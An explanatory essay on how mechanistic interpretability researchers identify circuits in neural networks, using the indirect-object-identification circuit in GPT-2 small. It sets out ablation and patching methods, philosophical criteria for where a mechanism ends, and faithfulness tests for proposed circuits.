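# How Circuits and Modules in Neural Networks Are Judged to Be Real, Bounded Mechanisms

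## Neural networks, circuits, modules and the question of boundaries

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations whose settings, called parameters, come from training on data, not from a programmer. Nobody therefore knows in advance how a trained network does what it does, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out. Its researchers usually study one ability at a time and propose that some part of the network, perhaps a few dozen components and the connections between them, is the mechanism behind it. Researchers who propose this are claiming both that these components produce the ability and that the rest of the network does not.

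"Mechanism" is a term from the philosophy of science. On the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism for a phenomenon is a collection of parts which, through their activities and organisation, are together responsible for it. The parts need not be close together. The phenomenon is the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain. For a network, researchers specify it by choosing a set of inputs and a measure of the output. A mechanism is always for a particular phenomenon and includes only what is relevant to it, so researchers have to make these choices before they can determine the mechanism's boundary.

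### A transformer as a graph

Most language models are transformers, and much of the work on circuits concerns an early and small one, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token is as the model's next word. Between input and output lie 12 layers. Through all of them, at each token position, runs a vector that researchers call the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position, and each layer adds to it:

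$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i) + m_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream as it enters layer $i$, $h_{i,j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in that layer, and $m_i$ is the output of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron). GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all.

An MLP works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, units that take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a nonlinear function. Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position up to it. When the query matches a position's key well, the head gives that position a large weight, which is called "attending" to it. The head then takes a value from the positions with large weights, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

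A computational graph represents the network's components as nodes and the routes between them as edges. The residual stream makes this graph very dense. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every component reads from it by a linear projection and writes to it by addition. Because the stream is a running sum, each component receives the output of every component in every earlier layer. Multiplying the later component's input weights by the earlier one's output weights, $W_I^2 W_O^1$, gives a "virtual weight" that describes how far the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 9,504 pairs in different layers, each a possible direct edge, not counting the MLPs. Many of these edges may carry almost nothing, since each head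 works in a small subspace of the stream and two heads can use subspaces that do not overlap. Still, the wiring has no gap at which a mechanism would obviously stop, so any boundary has to lie in how strongly the network uses its edges.

The choice of nodes is also open to dispute. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat the whole computational graph as a causal graph of the network. That graph is complete but far too large to read, so researchers have to choose coarser or fewer units: single neurons, heads, whole layers, or directions that cut across neurons. Mueller and colleagues complain that the field often leaves its basic units undefined. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and argue that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, heads and layers.

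### Circuits, features and modules

A circuit is a subgraph of the computational graph proposed as the mechanism for one phenomenon. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses features as the nodes and the weights between them as the edges, while later work on language models mostly uses whole components, such as attention heads, as nodes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines circuits as the minimal subgraphs responsible for a task, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) says that researchers typically claim only to have found a sufficient collection of components, not the smallest one. The two definitions can give different boundaries on the same evidence, because only a sufficient circuit can include a head that contributes nothing.

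"Feature" can mean a property of the input, such as a curved edge in a picture, or the activation pattern by which the network represents that property. Olah and colleagues use it in the second sense, defining a feature as a direction, or linear combination of the neurons in a layer. In the simplest case the direction coincides with one neuron, and a researcher can say what that neuron does. Often, though, features and neurons don't match one to one. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In a distributed representation, many units represent each item and each unit helps represent many items, sometimes because the network stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition). This also makes connections harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with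 five, the one connection is effectively 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

A module is a group of units with tighter connections to each other, or a more specialised function, than the rest of the network. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon's nearly decomposable systems, whose parts interact more strongly within groups than between them. A researcher must name a behaviour before looking for a circuit, but can sometimes look for modules by measuring only weights or activity. A circuit may include a few units from each of several modules, and one module may contribute to many circuits.

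### The indirect object task and the tools of intervention

The best-known circuit in a language model performs a grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John, who appears twice, is the subject. They generated the sentences from 15 templates, filled with random single-token names, places and objects.

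Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". For the intact model, it averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the measure because it cancels out anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that promotes names in general. It is also nearly linear in the residual stream, so researchers can estimate how much each component contributes to it.

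The phenomenon being explained depends partly on how it is measured. The model ranked the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, but gave the indirect object an average probability of only 49%. A later study, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. IOI was chosen for that study partly because a one-token answer is easy to score.

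To find out which components produce the preference for "Mary", researchers intervene on them. Mueller and colleagues give the general form. Let $m$ be the output measure, $x$ the input and $z$ the component's activation, which has the value $z_1$ in a normal run. Set it to $z_2$ instead and compare:

$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

The difference is the component's indirect effect. The techniques differ mainly in where $z_2$ comes from.

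Ablation replaces the component's normal output with something meant to be uninformative:

- Zero ablation uses zeros: set one head's output to 0 and see whether "Mary" still beats "John".
- Mean ablation uses an average: give the head its average output over many sentences with other names.
- Resample ablation uses the value from another input: give the head the output it had on a sentence about Alice and Bob.

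Setting a head's output to zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues therefore used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average, here taken over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is which and whether any name repeats, but keeps constant information, such as the fact that the head is outputting some name. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept the fact that one name occurs twice. What an ablation removes, and so what researchers learn from it, depends on the reference sentences.

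Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves the activations, and then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Patching finds only what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that copying from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate where the model represents the prompt's language, and might miss where it recalls the city.

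The direction of copying matters too. Copying an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from a corrupted run into an intact one (noising, the same operation as resample ablation) tests whether the intact activation is necessary. Suppose component C gives the right output only if A and B are both intact. Corrupting A alone then breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of A and B, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone doesn't break it. A researcher who patches single components in only one direction can therefore miss some that contribute to the behaviour.

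Path patching is a narrower variant that changes a component's effect only along chosen paths, such as its influence on the queries of one later attention head.

### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output, looking first for the heads that directly affect the logits, then for the heads that feed those, and so on towards the input. The circuit they proposed has 26 heads in seven classes. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both counts starting at 0.

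| Class | Heads | Acts at | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after the first "John" | copy information about "John" onto the following word |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and record that the name repeats, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | do the same by way of the trace that the previous token heads left |
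| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last word | steer the name movers' attention away from both "Johns" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last word | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the last word | write against the names they attend to, which lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the last word | take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

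Some heads fit their classes less clearly than others. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurred attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" members of their classes. Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one prefers "John", and one attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. Wang and colleagues say that they chose these eight arbitrarily, keeping every head outside the other classes whose effect exceeded 2% after the name movers were removed.

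They also did not search the MLPs, embeddings or normalisation steps for parts of the circuit, although the model cannot do the task when every MLP after the first is knocked out.

### Why these 26?

A stricter cut-off for the backup heads would have given a circuit of perhaps 20 heads. A looser one, or a search that included the MLPs, would have given a larger circuit. Wang and colleagues also describe a simpler alternative with 13 heads, which has no backup or negative heads and only two each of the induction and duplicate token heads. Their own total has also changed. The abstracts of the NeurIPS workshop and ICLR versions of *Interpretability in the Wild* both give 28 heads. The circuit's share of the model depends on the unit counted. It has 18% of the heads, but only 1.1% of the pairs of a head and a token position, which are the nodes that Wang and colleagues ablate.

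The statement that these heads are the mechanism for IOI combines three claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

A part matters to a phenomenon if intervening on it changes the phenomenon. This is the easiest claim to establish, and it is true of many parts, including some that aren't specific to the phenomenon. For example, zeroing GPT-2 small's token embeddings stops the model from distinguishing Mary from John, but it also stops the model from doing anything else with words.

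Saying a part belongs to the mechanism is a stronger claim than saying it matters to the output. In *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, Kaiser asks what separates the genuine components of a mechanism from correlates, redundant parts and background conditions. The embeddings might be a background condition for IOI, as oxygen is for mental arithmetic, and ablation alone cannot settle whether they are. Ablation can also understate the importance of a part that does belong. When a name mover is ablated and a backup head makes up the loss, the name mover looks less important than it was.

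Saying where a mechanism ends implies that nothing outside that boundary belongs to it. In a model with 144 attention heads, showing that 26 belong to a circuit does not show that the other 118 don't. Testing those 118 one at a time would not be enough, because two of them might each compensate for the loss of the other. Testing every possible set of heads is infeasible, since there are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ of them.

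Suppose two teams use the same sentences, measure the logit difference and treat heads as the units, but one includes 26 heads in the circuit and the other includes 20. If the circuits differ only because the teams chose different cut-offs, the boundary is a convention, though perhaps a useful one. For it to be more than a convention, some fact about the network would have to favour one boundary over the other regardless of the teams' interests. This might be a sharp fall in contribution just outside the boundary, or quite different search methods finding the same set of heads. Kaiser describes a realist position on which researchers' interests determine which phenomenon they study, but specifying that phenomenon closely enough also settles the boundary of its mechanism. The philosopher William Bechtel holds instead that scientists impose the boundaries.

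Neural networks are a good place to pursue the dispute because a researcher can intervene on any component and rerun exactly the same input. To test a proposed circuit, researchers remove it, run it alone or restore it in a corrupted run, and they look for rival circuits that perform equally well. They also change the inputs, the task or the training run to see whether the boundary stays the same, and they test whether the parts carry out the steps of a stated algorithm. For modules, they measure connections and activity. Distributed representations make it uncertain which units to study, so some researchers learn new units from the activations, and others build networks with known mechanisms to check the methods.

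## Philosophical arguments about what belongs to a mechanism

Philosophers have developed their accounts of mechanisms mostly from cases in biology. They start from the principle that every mechanism is the mechanism of some phenomenon, an idea the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the biologist Stuart Kauffman. A worm's habit of backing away from a touch on the head has a mechanism, but the worm itself and its nervous system do not. By the same principle, GPT-2 small has mechanisms only for the things it does, such as choosing "Mary" over "John".

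Biologists count anything that contributes to any of a muscle fibre's many activities as part of the fibre. Usually far fewer of these parts are relevant to contraction, and the boundary of the contraction mechanism depends on what makes a part relevant. Kaiser reviews five criteria for relevance: natural boundaries, strength of interaction, robustness, INUS conditions and mutual manipulability.

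### Four simpler criteria

Kaiser argues that the physical boundary of an object, such as a cell membrane, a skin or an insect's shell, is neither necessary nor sufficient to bound a mechanism. Muscle contraction depends on neurotransmitters outside the fibre's membrane, and a gecko's grip depends partly on things outside the gecko. Much of what lies inside the membrane or the skin contributes nothing to either phenomenon. Layers and attention heads are the nearest thing a transformer has to membranes, but layers fail as boundaries for the same reasons. The 26 heads in the IOI circuit are spread across 11 of the model's 12 layers, and each of those 11 layers also contains heads that Wang and colleagues left out.

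Where a mechanism has no wall, its boundary can be placed where interactions become weak. Simon used the strength of interactions in 1962 to describe nearly decomposable systems. For instance, the bonds between the atoms of a molecule are much stronger than the forces between molecules. Simon also gave a reason to expect such systems in nature: when something goes wrong in one, the damage tends to stay local.

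Kaiser objects that interaction strengths are hard to assess and compare, and that the cut-off for a weak interaction depends on researchers' purposes. Strong interaction also doesn't guarantee relevance. People need a beating heart to complete a word from its first few letters, but the heart is a background condition for that task, not part of its mechanism. Measurement is much less of a problem in a neural network, because researchers can read off every weight and activation. But they still have to choose a cut-off, and a component that feeds everything downstream can interact strongly with the IOI heads without doing anything specific to IOI.

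Stuart Glennan, one of the first philosophers in this literature to define mechanisms, required their parts to be robust, meaning that it should be possible in principle to take a part out and study its properties elsewhere. Biologists can do this with ATPases, proteins that transport ions across membranes and keep their properties when isolated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the requirement is too strong for some biochemical mechanisms, whose parts may exist only briefly.

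The requirement may also be too weak. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, imagines cutting a neuron crosswise into four large chunks. Each chunk changes state when the one before it does, so a causal chain runs from the neurotransmitter arriving at one end to the neurotransmitter leaving at the other. Nobody would accept these "quarter-neurons" as an explanation of how a neuron works. Yet they can count as robust in the sense that several independent instruments detect them, because instruments can measure the properties of a quarter-neuron as well as those of an ion channel. No instrument shows which pieces are components. An electron micrograph shows roughly how dense the material is in each region, and the biologist who reads it decides how to divide the material into parts.

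Requiring components to have stable properties doesn't help much, because almost any chunk has some. If components had to be the most stable pieces, every explanation would end in basic physics, which is not how biologists explain things. Franklin-Hall also tries an intermediate standard, which requires the properties that matter to the phenomenon to be at least as stable as the phenomenon itself, but finds that quarter-neurons meet it too.

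Regularity theories use the philosopher J. L. Mackie's idea of an INUS condition, which is an Insufficient but Non-redundant part of an Unnecessary but Sufficient condition. One name mover head cannot produce "Mary" alone, but it may be indispensable to a set of heads that together can. The set is unnecessary if another set, with backup heads in place of the name movers, would also suffice. The criterion therefore works fairly well when there is redundancy.

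A theory that relies on regularities alone has trouble distinguishing components from mere correlates. In another of Franklin-Hall's examples, the arrival of neurotransmitter always makes the cell membrane vibrate slightly, but the vibration has no effect on anything that follows. Because the vibration still reliably precedes the neuron's output, such a theory cannot easily explain why it is not a component. An experimenter could explain this more easily, because the neuron signals as before when the membrane is held still.

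### Mutual manipulability

Carl Craver built a criterion on such experiments in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Let $S$ be a system and $\psi$ what it does, and let $X$ be a part and $\varphi$ what the part does. According to Craver, three conditions are enough to establish that $X$'s $\varphi$-ing is constitutively relevant to $S$'s $\psi$-ing:

1. $X$ is a part of $S$.
2. Some change to $X$'s $\varphi$-ing changes $S$'s $\psi$-ing.
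3. Some change to $S$'s $\psi$-ing changes $X$'s $\varphi$-ing.

The changes have to come from ideal interventions, a notion from James Woodward's theory of causation. An ideal intervention on one thing can affect a second thing only through the first. If a drug meant to lower blood pressure also acts directly on the kidneys, a change in the kidneys does not show that blood pressure affects them.

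Craver based the conditions on how neuroscientists experiment. They damage or stimulate a part and watch the whole animal, and they also set the animal a task and watch the part. Each kind of experiment rules out things that the other would accept. Blood flow in the brain changes during mental tasks, and scans can detect the change. But preventing the increase in flow doesn't prevent the person from doing the task, so Craver concludes that blood flow is not a component. Stopping the heart would stop the task, but the heart fails condition 3 if the task leaves the heartbeat unchanged.

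Philosophers disagree about how much the mutual manipulability criterion can exclude. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, say that a part is irrelevant if manipulation fails in both directions, and that its status is indeterminate if manipulation works in only one. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that Craver himself applied the criterion more strictly in the blood-flow case, where he treated failure in one direction as enough for exclusion. This difference matters because a criterion has to exclude parts as well as admit them to show where a mechanism stops.

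### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that nobody can carry out the interventions that condition 3 requires, and Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini argued this again in 2017. A whole cannot change unless some of its parts do, just as the total of a bill cannot change unless some item on it does. So anything that changes $S$'s $\psi$-ing also changes at least one part, and it does not do so through the whole.

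Baumgartner and Gebharter consider three ways to describe such an intervention:

- The intervention changes the whole, and the whole then changes the part.
- It changes the part, and the part then changes the whole.
- It changes both at once, as a common cause.

The first two descriptions imply that a whole and its own part are related as cause and effect. Both sides of the debate rule this out because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. Saying a whole sentence, for example, doesn't cause you to say its first half. On the last description, the intervention is not ideal because it reaches the part by a separate route.

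Craver and colleagues answer by redescribing what the experimenter does. They treat the phenomenon as a process that starts with an input, $\psi_{in}$, and finishes with an output, $\psi_{out}$. To intervene "on the whole" is just to supply the input and let the process run:

$$I \rightarrow \psi_{in} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow \varphi \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow \psi_{out}$$

Every arrow here stands for ordinary causation between distinct events. The part is a stage in the process, and no whole acts on its own parts.

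Their main example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. The touch is the input and the backward movement is the output. In between, touch-sensitive neurons, including one called ALML, send signals through other neurons to the motor neurons and muscles. To establish that ALML belongs to the mechanism, Craver and colleagues ask for four results, which they call "matched interlevel experiments":

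1. Inhibition: when something touches the head but the experimenter keeps ALML from firing, the worm does not reverse, or reverses differently.
2. Stimulation: when the experimenter makes ALML fire by injecting current, the worm reverses.
3. Recording: when something touches the head and the worm reverses, ALML fires.
4. Matching: the firing in the inhibition and stimulation experiments is of the same kind as the firing in the recording, and the ranges overlap.

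The last condition is there because a word like "activation" can cover different activities. Suppose that a touch makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, while the experimenter's current makes it fire steadily at 80 spikes a second. The worm may turn in both cases, but the experiment with the current doesn't show what the bursts do. The activities can also differ in quantity. Stroking the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster, and extremely fast firing can kill the neuron. But no amount of stroking produces such rates, so we can't conclude that firing rate links stroking to the neuron's death. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general definition of "same kind" or of a sufficient overlap.

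They take these results only as evidence that ALML is constitutively relevant. On their view, it is relevant because it lies causally between the touch and the reversal, so that the touch causes the reversal at least partly through the neuron.

They also name two sorts of component that the experiments can miss. One is a redundant part. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma on its own, so removing one may make no detectable difference. The other is a standing condition, such as a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle that the pedals turn. Pedalling cannot move the bicycle without the bracket, but pedalling does not change the bracket, and stimulating the bracket does not drive the bicycle.

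### The four conditions in a network

Craver and colleagues developed their conditions with organisms in mind. The table extrapolates them to artificial networks, using the name mover head 9.9 as the candidate part.

| Condition | Worm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Touch the head while silencing ALML | Run an IOI sentence with head 9.9 ablated, and see whether the preference for "Mary" weakens |
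| Stimulation | Drive ALML with current | Copy the head's activation from an IOI sentence into a run on a sentence with unrelated names, and see whether "Mary" gains |
| Recording | Touch the head and record from ALML | Run IOI sentences and see whether the head attends to "Mary" when the model prefers "Mary" |
| Matching | Compare the induced firing with the firing after a touch | Check that the ablation removes, and the patch supplies, activity of the kind and size recorded on IOI sentences |

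Interpretability researchers already use parts of this scheme under other names. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) notes that they often require every node in a circuit to influence the output directly when ablated, even if it has no direct edge to the output, which is close to the inhibition condition. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses "interchange intervention" to mean setting a component to the value it takes on another input, and proposes treating "activation patch" as a synonym.

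Activation values from real runs are more likely to match the network's normal operating conditions than values a researcher invents. Multiplying a head's output by 20 and watching the model change is more like overstimulating a neuron. Even an ordinary patch can create a subtler mismatch, because the patched value may be normal for that head but occur alongside activations that no real input would produce with it.

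The form of ablation matters as well. Recording a head's output across IOI sentences shows what varies in it, while zero ablation also removes what stays constant, so the two experiments may be about different activities. Mean ablation matches the recording more closely because it removes the variation and keeps the constant part. But if later heads need that constant part as a background condition, mean ablation won't reveal it.

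Not all classes of IOI heads would meet the conditions. Ablating a negative name mover changes the output, but stimulating one lowers the score of "Mary", which is the opposite of producing the phenomenon. Negative name movers therefore fail the stimulation condition if it is taken literally. They may still belong to the mechanism, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for membership.

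Backup heads resemble the second kidney, and their self-repair weakens the results of ablation. But both kidneys normally work at the same time, while a backup head does some or all of its copying only after the name movers are gone. To the extent that it is idle in the intact model, it doesn't lie causally between the sentence and "Mary". It would belong to the mechanism for a different phenomenon, the model's ability to go on preferring "Mary" after damage. Whether the eight backup heads belong in the circuit depends partly on which of these phenomena the circuit is meant to explain.

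### Passing every test without carrying the effect

Baumgartner and Casini think that matched interlevel experiments no longer serve the purpose of the original criterion. Failing one of the conditions implies nothing, so the experiments can never show that a part lies outside the mechanism. In GPT-2 small, they would leave open whether each head outside the proposed circuit belongs to the mechanism.

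Baumgartner and Casini also doubt that the conditions are sufficient. Whether they are depends on what "causally between" means. If it means only that some causal path runs from the input through the part to the output, then recording plus either inhibition or stimulation is enough, and matching is unnecessary. If it means that an effect can travel the whole path in a single situation, even all four conditions together are insufficient.

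They show this with a small artificial system. The input can reach the output by two routes, one through a part $\Phi$ and one through another part $\Omega$. A background condition takes one of three values and determines which links are working:

| Background | Does the input affect $\Phi$? | Does $\Phi$ affect the output? | Experiment that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Inhibition |
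| 2 | No | Yes | Stimulation |
| 3 | Yes | No | Recording |

If an experimenter happens to run each experiment in a suitable background, $\Phi$ will pass all of them, with matching values. But in any background where the input affects the output, it does so through $\Omega$ and not through $\Phi$.

Researchers who study networks could easily make this mistake, because the prompt supplies much of the background. If they ablate a head on one sentence template, patch it on another and record from it on a third, the results might not describe any process that takes place on a single sentence. Running all the experiments on the same sentences, one at a time, removes much of this danger and is easy to do in a network.

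Baumgartner and Casini also recommend testing whether changing the input still affects the output when $\Omega$ is held at the value it would have had without the change. Path patching is closely related, since it also lets an effect through on some paths while blocking others.

Standing conditions cause a different problem. If the bracket is a component because it affects how pedalling moves the bicycle, then gravity, temperature and the friction of the road seem to be components too. Counting only parts of the bicycle would exclude them, but Craver and colleagues dropped the requirement that a phenomenon be the activity of some object, which had offered the obvious way to say whose parts count. The objection has less force for a network, because the computational graph gives a finite list of candidates that excludes external conditions such as gravity. But the list still includes embeddings,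 biases and normalisation steps, and nearly everything the model does depends on them.

Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own "no de-coupling" theory, which bases its definition of a constituent on the old objection that nobody can change a phenomenon without changing some of its constituents. A part of the phenomenon is a constituent if it belongs to a minimal set of parts such that every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one member of the set. This must remain true however many further causes researchers discover. Both kidneys are constituents under this definition, though they may belong to different minimal sets, and the bracket is not a constituent.

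The theory can exclude parts, but only inductively. Researchers keep looking for a way to change the phenomenon without changing any part of the proposed set, and they gain confidence as they fail to find one. The theory's standard is also very demanding. The 26 IOI heads alone would not meet it, because a researcher can change the logit difference by changing the output of the last MLP while leaving all 26 heads unchanged.

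### Whether boundaries are real

If no criterion cleanly separates a mechanism from its surroundings, perhaps mechanisms have no real boundaries. In a 2015 paper that Kaiser discusses, Bechtel writes that "mechanisms as bounded entities don't exist". He draws on neurobiological work by Shimon Marom, according to which many biological processes have no characteristic timescale. If so, nothing in nature marks when such a process begins or ends. Bechtel still regards sharp boundaries as an idealisation that helps scientists build explanations.

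Kaiser answers as a realist that if mechanisms have no real boundaries, it is indeterminate which parts belong to which mechanism, and the world contains only loose entities and activities. That seems implausible, but Bechtel may not need to accept it, since the claim can be read as being only about explanations. Hochstein argues in *Mechanistic Mayhem* that disputes about mechanisms often confuse the mechanism in the world, the model that represents it and the explanation that uses the model. A diagram of 26 heads is a model, so it can have a sharp boundary for clarity even if the influence of other heads fades gradually. The sharp boundary is an error only if someone takes it for a feature of the network.

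William Wimsatt, another philosopher of biology, raises a problem that would remain even if every boundary were sharp. In what Wimsatt calls interactionally complex systems, different theoretical perspectives divide the same system into parts whose boundaries do not coincide. GPT-2 small looks like such a system, since one researcher may divide it into heads and another into directions in the residual stream. A single head can write along many directions, and many heads can write along the same one, so neither division is a finer version of the other. Wimsatt still defends a piecemeal realism meant for a "messy world". Two sets of boundaries can both be real even if they cut across each other, as a country's river basins and language regions do.

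Realists such as Glennan answer that a precise choice of phenomenon fixes the boundary. For IOI, once the sentences and the output measure were fully specified, there would be a fact about which parts of GPT-2 small produce the result. However, Kaiser notes, following Bechtel and Robert Richardson, that findings about a mechanism can force researchers to redescribe the phenomenon it produces. The IOI heads discard the name that occurs twice and output the other, so on that description nothing in the circuit identifies indirect objects as such. A more accurate name for the phenomenon might be "preferring the name that occurs once". That wider phenomenon covers sentences that Wang and colleagues did not test, and its mechanism could have a different boundary.

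### Which parts to start from

The realist's answer also assumes an existing list of parts to sort into members and non-members, and quarter-neurons call that list into question. Franklin-Hall shows that quarter-neurons satisfy every version of the mutual manipulability criterion. Changing what reaches one quarter can change the neuron's output, and altering how the quarter responds to its input can change how the neuron responds to its own input. Exposing the whole neuron to neurotransmitter changes the quarter's output.

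The same trick works on a transformer. GPT-2 small's 12 layers can be divided into four blocks of three. Disrupting a block can destroy the preference for "Mary", and copying the whole residual stream at the block's output, at every position, from an IOI run into some other run restores it. The stream also varies with the names on ordinary inputs, and the copied values match the values it takes there because they come from the model itself. The four blocks form a true causal chain from sentence to answer, but this chain doesn't explain how the model picks out "Mary".

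Mechanists often say that a good explanation describes a system one level down, in terms of its immediate components. Franklin-Hall replies that "one level down" means the level of the components, so the rule has no content until there is some way to tell components from arbitrary pieces. Mechanists could accept whatever parts the scientists in a field normally use. Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as any group that taxonomists recognise as a species, which may pick out the right groups but does not explain what a species is.

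*Good Parts and the Explanatory Mosaic of Science* (2022), a conference paper, replies to this charge by defending the standard parts on the basis of robust explanatory relations, which it calls the explanatory mosaic of science. Biology has many such relations. Ion channels, for example, help explain nerve signals, heartbeats and the effects of poisons. Attention heads have a much shorter explanatory record. Engineers introduced them because they made models work better, and it is still an open question whether they are good units for explaining what trained models do.

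### One true decomposition or many

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers have assumed, without examining the assumption, that each network has a single correct decomposition, whatever one wants to explain. They quote phrases from two reviews of the field as signs of this assumption. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints", although they doubt that networks divide naturally into neurons, heads and layers. Bereska and Gavves refer to "the true, disentangled features".

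The assumption affects how researchers interpret their results. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of features from a network's activations. The experimenter's settings affect the length of the list, and a broad feature in one list may be split into several narrow ones in another. Researchers have no principled way to choose between the lists. This is a defect in the method if there is one true list. Williams and colleagues suggest that it may not be a defect, just as it is not a defect in biology to describe both organs and cells.

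Williams and colleagues argue by analogy with the life sciences, where mechanisms are nested inside other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a simple activity in the explanation of a reflex, but for someone who studies ion channels it is the phenomenon to be explained. Neither level is the only mechanistic one. They therefore favour explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often requires several models for different aims, some of which divide it along different boundaries. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The best decomposition for controlling a model's outputs may not be the best for detecting deception.

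The analogy supports only part of this. Organs, cells and molecules fit inside one another, so a realist can accept all of them and still hold that each level has its own natural boundaries. Heads and residual-stream directions don't nest, so they support pluralism better. Pluralism also does little to resolve the disagreement between the two teams that share the same phenomenon, measure, units and purpose but still draw circuits of 26 and 20 heads. If one circuit better predicts what happens under a new intervention, that is a reason to prefer it regardless of either team's interests.

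Prediction also gives pluralists some defence against arbitrary decompositions. If the second "John" in the sentence is replaced with a third name, someone who knows the 26 heads can predict that the duplicate token heads will have no repetition to detect, so the preference for "Mary" should weaken. Someone who knows only the four blocks of layers has no basis for a prediction. Comparing predictions in this way ranks decompositions only after researchers have tried them, so it does not supply the rule that Franklin-Hall found missing, but it does make the disagreement over joints partly empirical. If the decompositions that work best for control, for prediction and for detecting deception turned out to be much the same, that would be hard to explain unless the network had joints of its own.

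## Experiments that remove, isolate or restore a proposed circuit

If 26 heads are the mechanism for IOI, GPT-2 small should still prefer "Mary" when only those heads are working normally, and should lose the preference when they alone stop working. Researchers can also start from a corrupted run, on a sentence with unrelated names, and restore activations from an ordinary run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out the four possible tests:

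| Starting run | Intervention | Expected result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ablate the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Ordinary | Ablate everything else | The behaviour remains |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | Restore everything else | The behaviour stays absent |

The second and third tests both check whether a circuit is sufficient, but they can give different results. Activations restored in a corrupted run also reach components outside the circuit, which may then help produce the answer. Ablating everything outside the circuit prevents this.

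### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues turned such expectations into three criteria. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference over IOI sentences. To run the circuit alone, they mean-ablated every head outside it and measured $F(C)$. A backslash means "without", so $M \setminus K$ is the model with the heads in $K$ ablated.

- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
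- Completeness: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of $C$.
- Minimality: for every head $v$ in $C$, there is a set $K$ of other heads in $C$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

Removing components from a complete circuit has the same effect as removing them from the whole model. Minimality is a lenient requirement, since it is enough for a head to matter once some other heads have been removed.

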